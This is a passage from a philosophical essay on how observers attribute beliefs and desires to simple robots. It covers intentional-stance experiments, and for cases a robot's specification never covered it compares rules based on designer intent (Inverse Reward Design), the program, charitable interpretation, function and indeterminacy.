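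The mechanical answers are ambiguous too. In one story, iCub hands a ball to a girl who has pointed at it, and the supposedly mechanical description is that iCub tracked her hand movements. Datteri points out that tracking arguably requires an inner state that represents the hand and changes as it moves. Marchesi and colleagues had asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, not far from the middle. The researchers then revised 15 of the 35 pairs. Even with clearer sentences, choosing the mental description would not show that someone rejects a mechanical account, because a mechanism can consist of rules connecting beliefs and desires.

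Better questionnaires can solve only some of these problems. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a later version of the task in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* and found its structure reliable in two studies. Reliability shows that the items form a consistent measure, but not whether respondents believe the answers they choose. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers for valid and reliable self-report measures of the minds people attribute to humanoid robots. They included only 11, and most of the instruments did not measure this attribution separately from other things.

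Some experiments study the intentional stance indirectly, by measuring whether people follow a robot's gaze. To encourage the stance, researchers told some participants that a human controlled the robot's face. They told others that an algorithm did. The robot's gaze had a stronger effect on the participants who were told a human controlled it. Datteri objects that the researchers did not check what participants attributed to the face. In 2025, Marchesi and colleagues reported that adopting the intentional stance affects social attention during interaction with a humanoid robot.

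Researchers can get closer to what people expect of a robot by asking them to predict what it will do. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) recommend false-belief tasks because, when a belief is true, people might predict correctly from either the belief or the facts. To test whether people expect rationality, Datteri suggests adapting the experiment in which infants looked longer when a shape made a detour after its obstacle had gone. Researchers could show people the upright robot going round a cup, remove the cup and see whether they expect a straight path. But if Steward is right that people can expect efficient action without ascribing beliefs, this would test only whether they expect rationality.

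Measuring what people attribute to robots, however accurately, would not show that the attributions are true. The Pepper robot in the curtain videos had no working vision, so viewers who worked out what it had seen were attributing beliefs about the ball that it could not have formed by looking. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a human distract a Pepper robot and move a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it, which is a second-order belief. Thellman and de Graaf think robots arguably act mainly on first-order beliefs and desires. People who attributed the second-order belief were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation, so an attribution can affect how people treat a robot whether or not it is true. Thellman, Koenders and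 colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, note that second-order attributions to robots have received little attention.

The 2022 review found that the tendency to attribute mental states depends partly on the observer's age and motivation and on the robot's appearance. A designer could give the upright robot a friendly face without changing its program, and more visitors might say that it wanted things. On Dennett's view, their description should be judged by how well it predicts the robot's behaviour, however many people use it. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that researchers had hardly begun to measure how well such descriptions predict what robots do.

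## Rules for attributing attitudes where the specification is silent

Suppose the upright robot meets three of the awkward cases described earlier. It pushes at the shallow bowl, leaves the fallen bottle lying at the edge of the table, and stands up the wine bottle that the owner stores on its side. Of these cases, the specification covers only the wine bottle, and the designer wasn't thinking of stored bottles when she wrote it.

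An observer who wants to say what the robot believed and wanted that afternoon needs a way to extrapolate from the situations the designer considered to those the robot faced. She could go by what the designer intended, what the program does, what a rational agent would believe and want, or what the robot's states are for. She could also conclude that there is no answer.

### The designer's intention

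People seldom write down everything they want, so it is natural to ask what the designer was trying to achieve. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats this as a problem of inference. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She gives it a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that favours short routes and penalises grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her rule gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the rule literally may drive into it.

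Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written rule as evidence of what Alice wants, and only for the kind of place she had in mind. Since that place contained no lava, a rule that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the rule she wrote. Her silence about lava therefore gives no information about whether she minds it. They put this in a formula:

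P(written goal | true goal) ∝ exp(βV)

V is how well the robot would achieve the true goal if it followed the written one in the surroundings the designer expected. β measures how good the designer is at writing goals. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal.

Suppose the upright robot's designer could have written either "raise fallen bottles" or "lay bottles down". V is 1 if the instruction gets her what she wants on an ordinary table and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 3. A designer who wants bottles upright will write "raise" with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. One who wants them lying down will write it with probability about 0.05. Reading "raise" therefore multiplies the odds that she wants bottles upright by about 20. On a table without bowls, "raise fallen bottles" works equally well for a designer who would want bowls turned over and one who would want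 them left alone, so reading it doesn't change the odds between those two.

The same reasoning makes the wine bottle case uncertain, even though the specification covers it. In the room the designer imagined, every bottle on its side had fallen by accident. "Raise every bottle that lies on its side" and "undo accidents" would have had the same results there, so we can't tell from her words which she meant. She may also have wanted something she could not write down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, notes that the possible true goals need not match the goals a designer can write.

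A robot that is unsure what its designer wants still has to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample goals that fitted the written one and choose the route with the best worst-case result across them. They tested it on simulated maps of dirt, grass and 5 per cent lava, which appeared only in the test. It avoided lava much better than a robot that took the written goal literally, and could do so even when it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was then fairly likely to meet lava mislabelled as target. The cautious robot had to infer the possible goals from routes planned over the labelled squares, which made the inference harder.

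If the upright robot planned for the worst case, it would probably leave all three objects alone. With the bottle at the edge of the table, for example, the designer may have wanted no bottle on the table to lie on its side, in which case pushing it to the floor would count as a success, or she may have wanted her bottles in one piece. Leaving the bottle where it is avoids the worse outcome. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot this cautious would also avoid a pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be key.

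The inference is hard to use for attributing attitudes to the robot because it identifies what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the designer knows the true goal implicitly and that the machine must infer it. A machine that did so would have hypotheses about what someone wants, and would be a second-order system if those hypotheses are beliefs. The upright robot has no such hypotheses. If an observer makes the inference instead, the observer learns about the designer, just as someone who works out that a teacher wants her pupils to love Latin learns about the teacher.

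A defender of this rule can reply that the robot has state D because the designer wanted something, so her purpose is the best guide to what D is about. This is plausible for the wine bottle, where her purpose bears on the case, but it doesn't help with the bowl, because she had no view about bowls. The rule also gives the wrong answer if she makes a bad enough mistake. If she reverses a sign in the program and the robot consistently lays bottles down, her intention hasn't changed, but it would be strange to insist that the robot wants them upright.

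### What the program does

Where the specification is silent, one rule is to attribute attitudes according to the robot's program. This rule gives an answer in every situation, because the program always produces some behaviour, and an engineer can look up the answer without guessing what anybody would have said. For example, if the program makes the robot raise whatever lies on its side, then under this rule the robot wanted the wine bottle upright, regardless of what its designer had hoped.

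*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* contains a good argument against attributing the builders' goal to the robot. Alexander calls this a "confusion of levels", because the purpose was lost as soon as the builders turned it into code. In his story, the robot's intelligent side module learns about itself only by watching what the robot does. It misinterprets this behaviour as an outside observer might, concluding that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. When a colour-inverting lens makes the robot shoot at yellow things, the module is ashamed of having abandoned the quest.

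However, if the robot wants whatever its program makes it do, it can never do anything it doesn't want. The robot with the reversed sign would want bottles on their sides, and a robot that rams a cup on the way to a bottle would want to ram the cup. Similarly, if B is about whatever produces it, including shadows and bowls, the robot's beliefs can never be false. It is hard to recognise these states as desires and beliefs when the robot's own actions can't frustrate its desires and its beliefs can't be wrong.

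Part of this objection is easy to answer. A robot with a bent arm can still fail, because its gripper doesn't go where the program sends it, though Kripke's sceptic would dispute even this. Faults in the program are harder to explain. The best reply is to let one part of the program set the standard for the rest. The planning robot stores the goal "all objects upright" separately from its routines, so if its route planner sends it into a cup, it has acted against its own goal. This works, but it changes the original rule, because the robot's behaviour no longer determines what it wants. For a robot that stores no goal, the defender can follow Alexander and say that it wants nothing and merely runs its program. But this makes every mistake the designer's and leaves the question about the robot's attitudes unanswered.

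### The most rational interpretation

An interpreter who follows Davidson's principle of charity attributes mostly true beliefs and coherent attitudes to others. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, groups the principle with Dennett's intentional stance because both attribute the attitudes an agent ought to have in its circumstances. Where the specification is silent, an interpreter following this rule takes the best interpretation of what the robot does with ordinary bottles and extends it as rationally as possible.

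An observer can attribute attitudes to a robot without seeing its program, and she can test the resulting explanation. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes software that does this. In the paper's example, the software has records of a customer at a petrol station whom a stranger asked for directions, and of another customer who ran away when a car caught fire. When it then observes a customer running away as a stranger approaches, it can combine parts of the two earlier episodes to suggest that the customer felt threatened, although it has no record of a carjacking. The software matches things by the roles they play. It can compare a tired agent going to bed with a cold one going to a fire, because each object has properties that satisfy a desire.

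By the same method, an observer could match the bowl with a fallen cup. The robot goes to a fallen cup because it registers the cup as down and wants it upright, so perhaps it went to the bowl for the same reason. Stacy and colleagues call such results hypotheses because they don't follow logically from the information the software has. The results may also depend on the order in which the software consults its earlier experiences.

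Charity alone doesn't settle whether the observer should attribute a false belief about the bowl or an odd desire about its shape. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that almost any belief will fit an animal's behaviour if one adjusts the desire. For example, someone could say that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would kill the eagle. Bennett restricts such stories by tying beliefs to what the animal can sense and by assuming that its basic desires stay much the same unless its condition changes. This makes it unlikely that the robot suddenly acquired a desire about bowls, but it could still have wanted everything to be taller than it is wide since it was built. When rival explanations predict different behaviour, Bennett advises looking for the behaviour that separates them. The observer could put a flat book on the table.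 If the robot ignores the book, it is more likely that it mistook the bowl for a cup.

A more general objection is that real agents are not very rational. Jago notes that Dennett's method would predict an excellent mark for any first-year logic student who wants to give true answers, since an ideal reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The upright robot could miss an even simpler inference. Suppose it has stored its own width, 30 centimetres, and the width of the gap between two jugs, 25 centimetres, but its program never compares them. It drives into the gap and knocks a jug over. An observer who assumes that the robot is rational has to conclude, falsely, that it wanted to hit the jug or lacked one of the measurements.

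Stich (2011) argues in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that people don't interpret one another this way. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, the customer's first thought is that he isn't good at sums yet, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. Stich grants that people look for hidden motives when they can't imagine making the mistake themselves, but not when the mistake is an ordinary one.

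Dennett replies that one begins with perfect rationality and then "revises downwards as circumstances dictate". Jago asks how the revision should be measured. Dropping the beliefs that take the most steps to derive ignores the fact that agents reason better about some things than others. A mathematician who has spent months on a theorem can follow very long arguments about it and still have trouble with a simpler result. The robot's abilities are even more uneven, since it can plan a route with forty turns but can't compare two numbers.

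Jago prefers to set limits on what an agent believes, which is at least what it has judged to be so and at most what those judgements commit it to. He treats a judgement as a conscious act, and allows that a chicken may think that going to the farmer will get it fed without having judged that it will. The lower limit therefore doesn't help with the upright robot. An engineer could substitute the robot's stored records for judgements and count a consequence as believed only if the program can work it out. The robot would then believe both measurements without believing that it was too wide for the gap, which seems right.

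This repair requires the observer to know the program, which Dennett wanted to avoid. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots that both act like a woman, Mary, one by copying her inner processes and the other by different computations. Dennett attributes Mary's beliefs to both. But if beliefs depend on which consequences a machine can work out, the two robots may believe different things.

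### What the state is for

Pettit says that an agent typically brings about certain results because it was selected or designed to bring them about, or to follow procedures that identify goals. According to theories that derive content from function, this selection or design also gives B and D their content. One can turn this into a strict rule for gaps, which is to attribute only the content that a state's function gives it. D is for getting fallen bottles, cups and glasses upright, so the robot has no desires about bowls, corks or breakages. B is for registering fallen objects, and a bowl that sets it off causes a false alarm.

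Under this rule, the robot can make mistakes, which the program rule didn't allow, and we don't attribute hopes to it that the designer never built in. This limit resembles the "economy rule" in animal psychology, which forbids researchers to attribute more sophisticated thoughts to an animal than they need to explain its behaviour. Bennett accepted the economy rule for years before deciding that it wasn't based on any deep truth. He thinks that if two explanations predict different behaviour, researchers should test them, and if they predict the same behaviour, researchers should choose the simpler one just because it is simpler.

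His example is an animal that understands one, two and three and can tell when two groups are equal in number. One could say that it has no concept of four, or that it has the concept but can use it only when comparing groups of four with other groups. The second account adds both a concept and an obstacle to using it, and nobody should accept it without evidence for both. Likewise, someone could say that the upright robot really wants stored wine bottles to stay on their sides but that something prevents it from acting on this desire. Nothing in the machine is evidence for either the desire or the obstacle.

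The rule's weakness is that a state can do its job well while usually being wrong. Stich describes an animal that falls ill after one meal and from then on treats every similar food as poisonous. Most of its beliefs about those foods may be false, yet it survives, because eating bad food does more harm than avoiding good food. A robot's designer faces the same choice. Suppose that missing a fallen bottle is 20 times as bad as making a wasted trip. If p is the probability that a bottle is down, the robot should go when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21, about 5 per cent. A sensible designer might therefore let B occur when the chance is only one in ten. In nine out of ten such cases no bottle has fallen, even though the robot is working as she intended.

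A defender can argue, with Millikan, that B is about the occasions when a bottle really is down, because only those make the trips worth making. The trip to the bowl then involved a false belief, which it would not have if B meant only "there may be a bottle down". The argument is fair, but it relies on a difference between the cases that explain B's usefulness and the rest. Where the robot's history doesn't show whether B is for fallen objects or wide ones, an observer who attributes nothing beyond the function has to leave the question open.

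### Leaving the attitude indeterminate

Jago quotes W. V. Quine's remark that there is sometimes "just no saying" whether an attribution is true, even for someone who knows all the circumstances. Pettit's account of groups suggests when to expect this. In his example, rescuers on a beach have a plan for forming a human chain but no plan for making plans. A company does have a plan for making plans, so its attitudes in new situations, unlike the rescuers', are at least partly determinate within the range it is organised to handle.

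The upright robot has procedures for some new situations but not for others. Its planner can work out a route to a bottle in a place where no bottle has ever fallen, so its attitudes there are as definite as anywhere else. But it has no procedure for deciding which new kinds of object to set upright. On Pettit's view, that would be a reason to say it has no definite desire about the bowl, even though its program makes it push the bowl.

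Whether someone has a belief can also be indeterminate in situations that actually arise. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that people are often in states where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. Someone who is gradually forgetting an old neighbour's surname, for instance, may pick it out of a list but fail to produce it when asked. Schwitzgebel thinks that an account of belief in terms of dispositions can describe such states. In his later work, a person believes something if the way she acts, feels and thinks matches the typical pattern for that belief closely enough. He thinks that once her dispositions are known, there is nothing further to discover about whether she believes it.

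Suppose that a robot's lifting routine treats a bowl as fallen, but the routine that decides whether the work is finished treats the bowl as standing. The robot resembles one that believes the bowl has fallen in some respects but not in others. On Schwitzgebel's account, an observer can report this without also deciding whether the robot has the belief.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, has no objection in principle to in-between states, but he finds Schwitzgebel's argument for them unconvincing and thinks Schwitzgebel has failed to show that degrees of belief couldn't account for them. Degrees of belief may account for the states of some robots. A robot that stores a probability of 0.5 that the bowl has fallen is in a definite state of uncertainty. But the robot with two conflicting routines stores no such probability, and neither routine produces hesitant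 behavior.

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defends the rival view that beliefs are representations inside the believer, and emphasises that believers store them in various formats. Someone who holds this view could say that the robot has two definite records that contradict each other, and an engineer could confirm this by finding them. She might still have no reason to say that the robot believes one rather than the other.

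Logicians have a method for vague words that makes it possible to say something definite about an indefinite case. There are many acceptable places to draw the line between people who are tall and people who aren't. On this method, "he is tall" is true if it is true wherever one draws the line, false if it is false wherever one draws it, and otherwise neither. Using the method for a robot's desires is an application of it to a new subject, with completions of the specification in place of ways of drawing the line. If C is the set of acceptable completions, the rule is:

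assert A only if A is true on every completion in C

The eight completions described earlier differ over the bowl, the bottle at the edge and the order of two equally distant bottles. The robot raises an ordinary fallen bottle on all eight, so the observer can say that it wants such bottles upright. It tries to raise the bowl on four and leaves it alone on the other four, so she can't say that it wants the bowl raised or wants it left alone. She can still say that it will do one or the other, because that is true on all eight. The robot also raises the wine bottle on every completion, because the second line of the specification applies to any object on its side.

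This method assumes that the robot wants what it does on each completion, although McGregor and colleagues prove that many sets of beliefs and desires would fit the same behaviour. It also assumes that someone can say which completions are acceptable, since a robot that threw every bowl at the wall would still meet the four-line specification. The nearest existing procedure is the worst-case planning in *Inverse Reward Design*, which also considers many goals that fit what the designer wrote. But a robot has to do something even when those goals conflict, while an observer can decline to attribute an attitude.

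An observer should call a robot's desires indeterminate only after inspecting its program. Otherwise the claim becomes an excuse for not looking, which is the usual complaint about indeterminacy. If the planner contains explicit penalties for breakages and for bottles left lying, there is a fact about which the robot minds more, and an observer who calls the matter indeterminate is wrong.

### The three cases side by side

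The table applies the rules to one robot. Its program measures objects and classifies any object that is wider than it is tall as fallen. Its planner abandons any lift that it predicts will fail, but contains no penalties for breakage. Its designer wanted to undo accidents and keep her bottles from breaking.

| Rule | Pushes at the bowl | Leaves the bottle at the edge | Stands the stored bottle up |
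|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | No answer, since she had no view about bowls | Wants the bottle unbroken | Doesn't want it upright, so this is a mistake |
| Program | Wants the bowl raised | Wants the bottle left lying | Wants it upright |
| Most rational interpretation | Wants fallen objects upright and takes the bowl for one | Wants the bottle upright but believes that a lift would fail | Wants it upright and sees correctly that it is lying down |
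| Function and nothing more | False alarm, if B is for registering fallen objects; no desire about bowls | Wants the bottle upright; no attitude to breakage | Wants it upright; no attitude to why it is lying there |
| Indeterminate | No fact about whether it wants the bowl raised | No fact about whether it minds a breakage | Wants it upright, because every completion raises it |

The rules differ most in the case of the bowl. In the case of the wine bottle, the robot's action is a mistake only if we judge it by the designer's intention. This is a reason to be suspicious of that rule, because a robot with no idea why people lay bottles down can hardly want to respect their reasons. At the edge of the table, the rational interpretation and the function rule give almost the same answer, and both explain what the robot did without appealing to the designer's unwritten concern for her bottles.

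### Extending a goal to new things

One can also respond to a gap by changing the robot. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2017 paper with Mindermann on separating goals from errors, calls the underlying problem model splintering, which happens when the concepts behind a model or goal stop fitting the world. His remedy is concept extrapolation, which he discusses in an interview on AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

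In 2021 Armstrong illustrated the idea with a version of Alexander's robot that performs surgery and gets a reward for destroying blue cells. The robot notices that most blue cells are cancer cells, but that some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells aren't, and loose dye is floating about. It works out that its reward may be a rough stand-in for destroying cancer. It then acts cautiously with respect to all the goals it might have and asks its programmers which one they meant. Later it discovers that their answers are biased and starts to allow for this. Armstrong says that no robot would do any of this unless someone designed it to. One reader doubted that programmers could understand the robot's questions, since its concepts might be statistical patterns with no names, and saw no principled way to decide when the robot should ask.

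An upright robot with these abilities might notice that bowls never stay up and that the owner keeps laying the wine bottle back down. The wine bottle is harder to learn about, because its shape is no different from that of a bottle that has fallen over. Another reader raised a similar case, a factory machine that sorts two kinds of object but must leave the two samples in the visitors' display case alone. Exempting the samples makes the machine's concept of what to sort less natural, but it is what the manager wants.

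Armstrong's proposal describes how a robot could acquire an attitude about bowls, but it doesn't show which attitude the robot had before it asked. If the owner tells it on Monday to leave bowls alone and it changes its goal accordingly, it wants to leave them alone from Monday. A robot that asks also has beliefs about what people want, so it is no longer a first-order system. To give it the attitude, the answers must control what it does. In the discussion under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, one commenter imagined a robot that says it would like a wiser version of itself to decide what it wants, then goes straight back to shooting at blue things.

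### Predicting, judging and saying what it wants

The rules seem to conflict less once one considers what the observer needs to know. To predict what the robot will do with the next bowl, she should use the program if she can read it. If she can't, she can reasonably use the rational interpretation instead, allowing for the kinds of mistakes such machines make. The designer's intention is a bad guide here because the robot follows the program even when it differs from what the designer intended.

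Judging whether something went wrong requires a standard from outside the program. A repairer who checks the robot against its specification will find no malfunction in its handling of the wine bottle. The owner can still complain that the robot doesn't do what the designer intended, and inverse reward design is a good way to make that complaint precise. Her complaint is about the design, since the robot isn't responsible for anything.

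A standard of rationality isn't enough to decide whether to blame the designer. Stich compares two imaginary factory workers. Oscar's job was to stop operations that might cause an explosion. His data logically implied that one of them was dangerous, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. Otto had memorised the rule that a red light means evacuation. He saw the light but says that evacuating never occurred to him. A perfectly rational agent would have drawn both conclusions, but only Oscar has an excuse for missing his. The robot's designer is like Oscar if only a long and unfamiliar calculation could have shown that lifting near the edge tips bottles off, and like Otto if her own notes warned of it and she forgot to write a rule.

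An accurate forecast or a fair complaint doesn't establish what the robot itself wants. The evidence has to come from the robot's own states, including what they do, how they work together and what they are for. This favours the rational interpretation and function rules, provided that the observer checks them against the program. Under both rules, the robot in the table wanted the wine bottle upright. They don't settle what it wanted for the bowl, because the program records only that the bowl is wider than it is high, and the robot's history contains only objects that were both wide and fallen.

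For Dennett, a system's desires are those that the best predictive interpretation attributes to it, so he would object to separating prediction from the question of what the robot wants. But an engineer who predicts the robot's behavior by reading its program takes what he calls the design stance. She can predict perfectly without attributing any desire to the robot, so even on his view, her success gives her no reason to say that the robot wanted the bowl raised.
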